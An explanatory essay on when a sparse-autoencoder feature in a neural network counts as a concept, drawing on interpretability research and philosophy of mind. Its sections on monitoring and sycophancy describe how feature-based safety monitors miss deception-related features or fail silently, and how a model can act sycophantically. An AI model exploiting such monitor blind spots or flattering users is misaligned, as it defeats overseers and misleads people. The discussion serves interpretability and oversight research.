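# When a feature in a neural network's activations counts as a concept

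## What activations, features and concepts are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets these weights by adjusting them until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The finished network comes with no description of how it works. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the numbers a network computes between input and output. They often report that some pattern among those numbers stands for something, such as a city, a language, an emotion or a bug in a piece of code. Many of them call such a pattern a concept.

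In the best-known example, from May 2024, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had found "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" inside its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had found a combination of neurons that became active when the input mentioned or showed the bridge. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model's replies began to turn to the bridge. Whether the pattern counts as a concept depends partly on how one defines a concept and partly on what the researchers measured.

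### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. It does this in a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. These numbers are the activations. Unlike the model's weights, they change from one input to the next. Just as a list of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, which researchers call activation space.

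In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can come to depend on an earlier "bridge". The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field. Each adds its output to the list. Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives:

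activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the earlier blocks have added. Much interpretability research involves trying to separate this sum into its parts.

Neurons are inside the MLP block. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what each neuron responds to. The residual stream has no such step. One could mix all its axes together and undo the mixing in the weights that come next, and the model would behave identically. For this reason, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve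 the word "neuron" for places where the architecture makes the individual axes special.

### Directions

Where single axes mean nothing in particular, researchers look for directions. A direction is a fixed arrow in activation space, and projecting an activation on it measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and take the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length one. To project, multiply the numbers pair by pair and add up the products:

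(3, 0, 3) gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3

(0, 3, 3) gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3

(3, −3, 0) gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0

The first and last activations both begin with 3, but the direction is strongly present in one and absent from the other, so the first number alone isn't enough to tell whether an activation contains the direction.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent things in this way, with the projection showing how strongly the thing is present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an image model in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. It did not hold for the raw pixels, so the additivity comes from the network's processing. A strong form of the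 hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, has known counterexamples. Barez and colleagues regard the linear view as a useful approximation that works in some settings.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early work looked for meaning in single neurons and sometimes found it, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular but disputed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions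 at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these overlapping directions interfere with one another. If two directions of length one have a projection of 0.05 on each other, a strength of 10 along the first adds 0.5 to the strength measured along the second. This interference does little harm when each feature is rarely present, because two features seldom occur together and a function like ReLU can cut off the small residue. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it represented more of them. This experiment shows that superposition occurs in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

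### Sparse autoencoders

To recover the many overlapping directions that may sum to an activation, researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. Its two steps involve the activation, x, and a much longer list of numbers, f, with one number for each element of a learned dictionary.

Encoder: f = ReLU(E x + a)

Decoder: x̂ = D f + b

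E and D are tables of learned weights, and a and b are learned offsets. Every column of D is a direction in the original activation space, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, with the numbers in f as the weights. Training then makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of activity in f, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Because the ReLU can output exact zeros, minimising the loss leaves most of f at zero for any given token, so the reconstruction uses only a few directions. The SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every number in f and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Researchers prevent this by holding the columns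 at length one or by counting their length in the penalty. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f, but the basic method is still in use, for instance in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

An SAE feature is one element of this dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input. Bricken and colleagues studied 4,096 of them, from a layer of 512 neurons. For the Golden Gate Bridge work in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million elements on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the elements never became active in a sample of ten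 million tokens. The information an SAE leaves out can matter a good deal to the model's performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-element dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

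The loss doesn't depend on whether a feature represents bridges or anything else meaningful. It also doesn't depend on what the model's later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw this second property as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as a separate check on its interpretation.

Researchers label a feature after finding it. They collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or another language model proposes a description that fits them. Templeton and colleagues had the model Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating passages for each of four selected features matched the feature's description. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strongest activations of the bridge feature, which were essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker activations also occurred on references to similar bridges, tourist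 attractions and other monuments.

### Probes and interventions

An SAE extracts features from the activations, and researchers then work out what those features mean. To build a probe, researchers instead choose a property first, label examples that have it and examples that lack it, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may never use it.

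To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers intervene by changing an internal state and observing what changes downstream. Ablation removes a direction from the state. In the three-number example, it subtracts three times the direction from (3, 0, 3), which leaves (1, −2, 2), whose projection onto the direction is zero. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, as Anthropic did with the bridge feature.

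### Vehicle and content

Papers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and nodes in a circuit among the internal objects called features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), it is a pattern in the input data rather than part of the network.

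The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found both senses of "feature" within single papers. In a 2020 article on image models, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. They also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to dogs. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" and did not firmly commit to any. Sharkey and colleagues call the elements of an SAE's dictionary "latents" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

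Williams's remedy is to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, as philosophers of mind do. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the Anthropic case, the vehicle is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, and the content, if the label is right, is the Golden Gate Bridge.

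Separating the two makes it easier to see which claim a result supports. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that what a model represents and which of its parts carry that content are separate research questions. A probe might show that a layer holds information about bridges without identifying any part that works as a unit. A researcher might also find a direction with strong, regular effects and not know what it represents. Before either question is settled, the neutral term "candidate feature" is useful for any neuron, direction, subspace or dictionary element that someone has proposed as a vehicle but nobody has yet tested.

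### Three questions in one claim

"This is the model's concept of a bridge" sounds like a single claim, but someone could accept part of it and reject the rest.

One requirement is that the feature be a real unit. An SAE returns a dictionary of features whatever data it is given, and a dictionary of a different size may divide the same activations differently. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, and they left the question open. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that there must be one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which is the real level, and a decomposition of a network may likewise be good for one purpose and poor for another. The requirement still applies in a weaker form on this view, because an artefact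 of the SAE's training would not help predict or change the model's behaviour at any level.

It can also be unclear what a feature is about. Texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge also tend to mention San Francisco, contain the words "Golden Gate", and concern a famous landmark. A feature that tracked the bridge, the city, the words or famous landmarks would be active on much the same passages. To choose among them, we need examples where some are present without the others, and an account of what makes one of them the feature's content.

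Finally, a unit that exists and concerns the bridge might still not be a concept. It might only detect the bridge and trigger a fixed response, as a smoke alarm does with smoke. Or it might be only a habit of behaviour, so that strengthening the direction just makes words about the bridge more likely. Templeton and colleagues warn against a similar confusion when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Many philosophers require more of a concept than Barez and colleagues, who define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and who expect a feature associated with it both to predict its presence and to affect behaviour.

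### Monitoring and editing

People who oversee AI systems act on these labels. Barez and colleagues describe a monitor that follows SAE features while a model writes its answer, and pauses the model when features labelled "explosives" activate others related to potassium nitrate. The monitor's reliability depends on the accuracy of those labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a critical response to the bridge work, uses Anthropic's own ratings to argue that labels can be inaccurate. The median passage that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and by the critic's rough reading of the graph, the label fits fewer than a tenth of the activations. A system that shut down whenever a similarly named "code error" feature became active would therefore often stop when there was no error, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through. A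 reply to the post objected that weak activations affect the model's predictions less than strong ones, so a plain count exaggerates the problem. That is a fair description of the model, but anyone running such a monitor still has to choose a threshold.

Missed cases are harder to notice. A safety team that examines only the thousand features with the most alarming labels will overlook any feature with a harmless label that contributes to deception. Editing can also miss things. If a direction is only one of several ways the model encodes some dangerous knowledge, certain prompts can still elicit that knowledge after the direction is ablated. Barez and colleagues stress that such failures are silent, because a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error.

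## What philosophers require for having a concept

Philosophers developed their accounts of concepts with people and animals in mind, but most of these accounts imply tests that a feature in a network could pass or fail. Some philosophers take a concept to be an item in the mind, like a word in an inner language. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, take it to be an ability, so that having the concept of a cat might consist in telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. A direction in a network's activations could itself be a concept on the first view, but on the second it could only be part of the mechanism underlying one. On the second view, a researcher would therefore have to examine how the network uses the direction as well as when it becomes active.

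### Fodor's five conditions

Jerry Fodor held the item view, and in a 1998 book he set out five conditions for any theory of concepts. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, quote all five and turn most of them into tests for image models. Applied to a candidate feature, the conditions come to something like this:

| Fodor's condition | What a candidate feature would have to do |
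|---|---|
| Concepts act as mental causes and effects | Affect what the model computes next, in a way that fits its content |
| They apply to things in the world | Be right about some inputs and wrong about others |
| They are constituents of thoughts and of one another | Recur with the same content in many different combinations |
| Many of them are learned | Arise in the model's own training |
| They are public | Be something that other systems can have too |

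Lovering and Pavlick leave out the condition about learning because nearly everything in a trained network meets it. The condition is still useful for SAEs, since an SAE may have learned some features that the model did not.

Pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so a change in output isn't enough to meet the condition about causes. Lovering and Pavlick require a specific effect. Suppose that one of an image model's labels applies only to fuzzy ovals. Removing "oval" from the internal state should reduce the model to guessing about that label and should not affect labels unrelated to ovals. Lovering and Pavlick also consider Fodor's word "mental". A person can think "if it were raining, I would stay in" on a dry day, so having the concept of rain must involve more than reacting to rain. A feature for rain should likewise be able to have its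 effect when there is no rain to detect.

The condition about constituents distinguishes concepts from detectors more than the others do. Lovering and Pavlick illustrate it with an example from a 1988 paper by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. A thinker can draw this conclusion only by treating "rabbits" in the two premises as the same, not just similar. Lovering and Pavlick therefore require a single procedure that sorts every occurrence of a concept under one heading. Their procedure is a probe, which the model does not use in its ordinary operation. They count the probe as part of the system under test. This is reasonable for their purposes, but a system could then pass even if the network inside it never treats the two occurrences of "rabbits" as the same.

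They also require that a researcher can remove one constituent and leave the others intact, as removing John from "John loves Mary" leaves "loves Mary" with a gap before it. The composites in their tests are plain conjunctions, such as horizontal, clean-edged and rectangular, where order makes no difference. They acknowledge that this leaves out the harder cases. "Mary loves John" has the same constituents as "John loves Mary", and a network could do well on conjunctions but be unable to distinguish those two sentences.

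### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from 1982, makes recombination a requirement on thought. It holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that the bridge is red and that the tower is tall must be able to think that the bridge is tall. *The generality of particular thought* criticises two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. It adds the proviso that the constraint holds for some reasonable range of things and properties, so a thinker need not be able to think that the bridge is divisible by seven.

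A network might only appear to meet the constraint. Suppose there are 20 structures and 30 properties, which make 600 possible thoughts of the form "a is F". The network could have a separate pattern for each thought, or it could have 50 reusable patterns, one for each structure and property, and a way of joining them. Thoughts about the same structure, such as a bridge, share a pattern only in the second case. The outputs might be the same in both cases for combinations that were in the training data, so the useful tests are combinations that weren't.

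Adding directions together is not a sufficient way of joining them. If an activation is simply a sum of directions, then

bridge + red + tower + white = bridge + white + tower + red

and nothing in the sum records which of the two is red. A transformer has a separate activation for each token, which helps, but the problem returns as soon as one token's activation has to carry both facts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a partial solution that Feng and colleagues found in 2024. They trained one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries and a third to determine which name went with which country. From a model's activations they could then read off that, say, Greg lives in Italy. The vectors for a name and its country shared values in one part of activation space, which the researchers call a binding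 subspace. Chalmers considers the method suggestive but still highly regimented, since someone has to choose the categories beforehand. It does show what a feature would need in order to satisfy Evans: besides being active at the right time, it would have to be something that the network can bind to one property or another.

### Recognising the same thing again

Ruth Millikan (2000), in *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, begins by asking what an animal needs concepts for. She uses the term "substances" for things one can learn lasting facts about, including individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk, and kinds such as mouse. Someone who learns that Xavier knows Greek, or that ice is slippery, can rely on that fact at the next encounter because of some real connection between the encounters. One can learn nothing comparable about red squares beyond what one can learn about red things and about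 squares.

Remembering such facts is worthwhile because most of a thing's properties can't be observed most of the time. A cat scratches only if somebody disturbs it, and Xavier is seldom speaking Greek when you meet him. But this also makes the knowledge hard to apply, because if a thing appears different at each encounter, the animal has to work out that it is the same thing. Millikan's example is a hungry person who knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator. If the person stores one fact under a mental symbol, such as a diamond, and the other under a heart, neither fact will help unless the person grasps that both are about yogurt.

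For Millikan, the concept of a substance is an ability to re-identify it through varied appearances, so that what one learned about it on one occasion is available on another. People recognise members of their family by face, voice, footsteps, handwriting and clothes, none of which defines the person or works every time. Millikan writes that someone skilled at identifying a thing can still make mistakes, just as someone skilled at walking can still trip. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, describes how her mother, at the age of three, insisted that her own father was "Uncle Albert" when he came home without his beard. The child had made a mistake about her father, rather than having an odd concept that covered both men.

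If that is right, a bridge feature that is sometimes active on other bridges could still be the model's way of thinking about this one. The inputs that activate a feature do not determine what it is about. Theories of reference try to explain what does. Millikan distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the set of means by which someone identifies a thing, along with their expectations about it. A child and an organic chemist both have the concept of sugar but have very different conceptions of it. When interpretability researchers collect the passages that most strongly activate a feature, they learn about something closer to a conception. Two models might recognise the bridge by different cues and still share the concept. This is one way to reconcile Fodor's requirement that concepts be public with the fact that no two networks have the same vectors.

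Millikan adds that having a concept involves some grasp of what sort of thing one can learn about its object. It makes sense to wonder how tall Mama is, but not how tall gold is. Someone who has the concept of a particular bridge will expect its location to be the same next week and its traffic to be different. For a feature to meet this requirement, the model should generalise selectively from what it reads about the bridge, carrying some kinds of information over to later mentions and dropping others.

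### Why the same vector twice is not enough

Millikan denies that a mind re-identifies a thing whenever the same inner state recurs. The corresponding claim about a network is that it re-identifies a thing whenever the same direction becomes active again. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, retell her example of Zak, a philosophy professor who has lost part of his memory after a stroke. Every morning he sees the same doctor, reads the name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but he never remembers having met the doctor before. Even if exactly the same inner state recurs each day, Zak does not re-identify Dr. Helm, because Monday's meeting makes no difference to how he understands Tuesday's.

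A direction in a language model could recur in the same way. Suppose a prompt mentions near the start that the Golden Gate Bridge closes at nine tonight, and several pages later describes a driver who leaves San Francisco at ten, heading north over "the big orange bridge". A researcher with an SAE might see one feature active in both places. Whether the model has treated the two as one bridge depends on whether the closing time affects what it works out about the driver. If it doesn't, the vector has only repeated. A network can also re-identify something without repeating a vector. Its states for the bridge in a photograph and in a sentence might have little in common, but it would still have re-identified the bridge if later layers used information from one when processing the other.

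For Papineau and Shea, re-identifying a thing means being able to use two representations of it as the middle term of an inference, as "yogurt" links the two facts about lunch, whether to act or to work out something further. They compare this with a problem in neuroscience. Brain regions that represent different attributes of one object may fire in synchrony, to within milliseconds. This could be how the brain marks the attributes as belonging together, or it could be a side effect. The decisive evidence would be observing the brain use the synchrony when it processes those attributes further. Similarly, a researcher can measure how close two activation vectors are, but the network may or may not use that closeness.

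Meng and colleagues' 2022 experiment on the language model GPT-J, which Chalmers discusses, illustrates partial success. They altered a middle layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the new information carried over to a different task. But later work found that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not elicit the Eiffel Tower, and that this kind of editing handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. By Millikan's standard, the information was available when the model started from the tower but missing when it started from Rome. These failures may reflect the editing more than the model, since ordinary training might store the same fact in several places and the researchers changed only one.

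Millikan holds that accepting an identity amounts to merging two mental symbols into one. Papineau and Shea object that people can come to doubt an identity they have long accepted. Someone might believe for years that the actor Cary Grant is Archie Leach, then read something that suggests Archie Leach is really Clark Gable. If the symbols for Grant and Leach had merged, this person would have no separate Leach symbol with which to doubt the identity. One repair they suggest is that the brain may treat two symbols as the same for one piece of reasoning and keep them apart for another, though they admit that this would make Millikan's view less interesting. This weaker version is probably more useful for neural networks, because it lets us ask for which tasks a model treats two things as the same, instead of whether it has the concept.

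The same standard helps with units that respond to more than one thing. Millikan's *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, a reply to commentators, gives the example of a person who mistakes twins for one man and so has an equivocal concept, one that is not definitely of either twin. The concept is equivocal because the person stores facts about both twins together. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars would involve the same confusion only if the network applied to cars what it had learned about cats.

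Millikan also says in the reply that her theory covers only concepts of substances. She counts many things as substances, and allows that one can learn lasting things about war or dinnertime, so deception might qualify too. In her view, concepts of properties require instead the capacity to combine the property in thought with other subjects, which is close to Evans's constraint. Merely responding selectively to a property, as in a reflex, requires no concept.

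### A less demanding account

Some philosophers require less of neural networks. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) adopts a two-part account of having a concept that requires neither consciousness nor mental states. A network has a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, if its activation patterns pick those things out. It has the concept's meaning if it represents some of the relevant inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

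Räz looks for evidence of the second part in concepts that help with several labels at once. Bau and colleagues found that a network trained to classify scenes had a unit that responded to airplanes. The unit was useful for recognising both airfields and hangars, although "airplane" was not one of the network's scene labels. This is suggestive, but a unit for grey tarmac would also help with both, and few people would say that it embodied an inference. Räz acknowledges a related problem with the first part, which is that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

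Räz's account excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to fail to represent what is there, and any content that people cannot understand. The second exclusion is odd if the question is what the network has, because a state could then become a concept just because our understanding improved, with no change in the network. Interpretability researchers often adopt a similar standard. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) borrow Gilles Deleuze's idea that concepts are differences and list four criteria for extracting them: people should be able to interpret the results, the method should be simple, the set of concepts should be diverse, and repeated runs should give similar results. None of these criteria requires the network to use what the method extracts, though they later show that some of their directions affect outputs.

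A thermostat shows how much the stricter accounts exclude. It has a state that separates cold rooms from warm ones, so it has something like an extension. But it registers no relation between cold and anything else, so it fails even Räz's test. It also cannot represent that the garden is cold or that the room is damp, as Evans would require. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, but one can accept that without crediting it with a concept of temperature.

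It is less clear whether an edge detector in an image network counts as a concept. The network learns it, it contributes to almost every label, and later layers combine simple detectors into complex ones, such as window, wheel and body detectors into a car detector. If usefulness across labels is a sign of inferential relations, Räz's account seems to count it as a concept. The stricter accounts do not. A car detector that the network computes from edges need not contain "edge" as a part that one could remove while leaving the rest in place. The network also stores nothing about an edge that it could use when the same edge appears again. The detector responds only to the current input, which Millikan would class with reflexes.

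The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues extracted from a small language model includes a feature for verbs ending in "-ing". On Räz's account this could well count as a concept, because it has a clear extension and a model that predicts text presumably connects the ending with the words that can come before and after it. Fodor, Evans and Millikan would require more. A three-year-old who says "I'm running" uses the ending correctly but has no concept of a participle. To have one, the child would need to be able to think something about the ending, such as that "growing" has it and "grew" does not. Many language models can answer questions about the ending, but showing that they use this feature to do so would take further evidence, since it might only help them write grammatically.

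### Sycophancy without the concept of sycophancy

Chalmers makes a similar point about a feature that matters more for safety, the sycophancy feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He describes it as active when the model is being sycophantic, but points out that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Sycophancy looks more like a character trait or a disposition to behave in a certain way. The model may have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, in which case it would also be using the concept, but the published results do not establish this.

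He therefore prefers the neutral word "feature" and suggests that features fall into several groups. Many probably correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some may correspond to whole propositions, which, unlike single concepts, can be true or false. For example, one feature seems to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe. Others may correspond to attitudes, such as the model being uncertain about something or having it as a goal. A sycophancy feature would correspond to a property of the system itself. Still other features may carry information that is useful to the network but that no one can easily interpret.

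A log of a system's active concepts, which Chalmers thinks SAEs might one day provide, would leave out much of what an overseer needs to know. A monitor that relied on it alone could go badly wrong. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the overseer knew the proposition, they would also need to know the system's attitude to it, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

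Chalmers gives no procedure for telling a trait from a concept, but his argument suggests one. In the first test, the model reads a story in which a courtier flatters a king, and is asked for a blunt assessment of the courtier. The concept of sycophancy should be active, since the model has to recognise flattery and reason about it, but the trait should be absent. In the second test, a user shows the model a poor poem and hints that they want praise. A model with the trait will praise the poem effusively, and it could do so without representing what it is doing. A feature that is active only with the poem is a better candidate for the trait, and one that is active only with the courtier is a better candidate for the concept. If the feature is active in both cases, the experiment doesn't settle which it is.

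### Parts of a vector and parts of a meaning

Fodor's requirement that concepts be constituents of thoughts might seem to suit SAEs well, because an SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) examines a view that goes further, on which the meanings of words consist of features. The meaning of "king" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. When a sentence mentions a toy lion, the network might remove *ferocious* from the representation of "lion" and add *cuddly*. One could quickly argue that something like this must be true, because if certain features add up to the activation, they are its parts.

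Grindrod replies that SAE features may be parts of the activation without being parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many of the strips would be duplicates, and we could rebuild many words by recombining them. Words that share a strip do have something in common, but it concerns the font and the position of the letters, which are no guide to what the words mean. Unlike the strips, SAE features can often be interpreted, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of the composition view. But the argument for that view then has to rest on interpretability, because successful reconstruction is not enough to establish it.

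One of Grindrod's examples is the word "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth", chosen because only four features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary are noticeably active on it. One is for forms of the word "grow", one is for "-ing" endings, one seems to concern first-person contexts, and one is for verbs to do with the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they are disappointing as an analysis of its meaning, because the "grow" feature supplies nearly all of that meaning. Random samples from larger dictionaries include features for salt, for air conditioning systems and for the keyword "namespace" in code, none of which looks like a basic ingredient of other meanings. Grindrod concludes that features are better seen as further meaningful items alongside words, with each item's place determined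 by its similarity to the others.

Fodor defended a theory of meaning components with Jerrold Katz in 1963 but later turned against the idea. One of his objections is the residuum problem. Whatever is red is coloured, which suggests that *colour* is part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning, which distinguishes red from other colours, should then be a possible meaning on its own. But anything it applied to would already be red, and so coloured, which makes the *colour* part redundant. Grindrod adds that features make the problem worse because they vary in strength. It is hard to say what "king" would mean with *royal* at half its usual level.

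Defenders of the composition view have some replies. Fodor complained that philosophers had produced hardly any successful definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". Grindrod suggests that earlier theorists failed because they assumed that a component is either present or absent, whereas features contribute by degrees. Fodor also relied on W. V. Quine's argument that nobody can draw a non-circular line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Noam Chomsky answered that finding the line is a task for empirical research, and features extracted from large amounts of real language might be part of that research. There is little sign that children learn basic meanings first and then assemble them, and Grindrod treats this as an open question. Grindrod takes no side on the residuum problem. A defender could say that subtracting *colour* from the vector for "red" leaves a perfectly good vector,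 which need not express anything a speaker could mean, but this reply keeps the subtraction valid only by giving up the idea that every part is itself a meaning.

SAE training also gives a specific reason to expect the wrong parts. Suppose that a network represents a blue square by adding a *blue* direction and a *square* direction, each of length one and at right angles to the other. An SAE can rebuild the activation in two ways:

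*blue* at strength 1 and *square* at strength 1: penalty = λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

*blue square* at strength √2: penalty ≈ 1.41λ

The reconstruction is equally accurate in both cases, so the loss favours the single combined feature whenever the dictionary has room for it. With three colours and two shapes, the SAE needs six combined features instead of five simple ones, a small increase for a large dictionary. Sparsity can also distort general features. An SAE that has a feature for the name Lily may learn another for women's names other than Lily, because then only one of them has to be active at a time. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that trains some features to do more of the reconstruction on their own, reduce both effects. Grindrod sampled one and still found little that resembled basic meanings. Its most general group included a feature for forms of the verb "to be" and another for database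 operations.

The network in the example has separate directions for *blue* and *square* and can combine each with others, as Evans's constraint requires. But a large SAE might have features only for combinations such as *blue square* and *red square*, as if the network had a separate pattern for each one. Someone who applied the constraint only to the SAE's features would then conclude that the network lacks the concepts *blue* and *square*, which it may well have.

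## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier's activations and label one of its features "dog". In a set of test photographs, the feature fires on 950 dogs and on 50 foxes at dusk. If the label is right, the 50 foxes are errors. But the feature might instead represent "dog or fox at dusk", in which case it made no errors and the researchers mislabelled it. The counts fit both descriptions, and testing more photographs of the same kinds would not show which is correct. A developer would try to fix the classifier in the first case but only rewrite the label in the second.

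Choosing between the two requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Such theories are based on the state's causes, its effects, or both. Chalmers observes that causes work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that effects often don't determine the content, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

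### Information

In 1981 Fred Dretske argued that a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise his definition. A state carries the information that p when the probability of p, given the state and some background conditions, is 1. For the dog feature:

P(dog, given that the feature fires) = 950 / 1,000 = 0.95

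P(dog or fox at dusk, given that the feature fires) = 1,000 / 1,000 = 1

By this standard, the feature carries the information that there is a mammal, and that there is a dog or a fox at dusk, but not that there is a dog. Some theorists require only that the state make a proposition more probable. The feature then carries the information that there is a dog, but also that there is a fox at dusk. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 test photographs show dogs and 100 show foxes at dusk. When the feature fires, the probability of a dog rises from 10% to 95%, and that of a fox at dusk rises fifty-fold, from 0.1% to 5%.

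Dretske allowed for error by separating what a state represents from the information it carries now. On his account, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the system's learning period. If every photograph that activated the feature late in training showed a dog, its content is "dog", and later activations by foxes are errors. This is easier to check for a network than for a child, because one can search the training set. But a single photograph of a fox at dusk that activated the feature at that stage would widen the content. The account also seems to make content a matter of luck. Such a photograph would have activated the feature if the training set had included one, and it is hard to see why its omission should make the content narrower. One could answer that the background conditions include good light, but poor light is normal for a camera that films a field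 overnight.

Dretske's definition applies equally to SAE features and neurons, whether or not the network uses them. A neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars carries the information that one or the other is present.

### The disjunction problem

Fodor saw a general difficulty, called the disjunction problem, for theories on which a state is about whatever causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse also causes in poor light. If causes fix content, the state means "dog or horse in poor light", because both cause it. Adding the cause of every apparent error to the content in this way would leave no errors. Causes also come in chains. Light reflected from the dog reaches the camera and becomes a pattern of pixels, and correlation alone does not explain why the feature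 should be about the dog rather than the pixels.

Fodor's own solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, is that mistaken responses depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra only because zebras make people think of zebras, and zebras would still do so if nobody ever painted a mule. To apply this to the dog feature, a researcher could retrain the network in two ways, once to stop the feature responding to dusk foxes and once to stop it responding to dogs. If the fox response can be removed while the dog response stays, but removing the dog response always removes the fox response too, the content is "dog" and the foxes are errors. If each response can survive without the other, "dog or fox at dusk" is the better description. A neuron for cat faces and car fronts would probably show this second pattern, since it is hard to see why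 either response should depend on the other.

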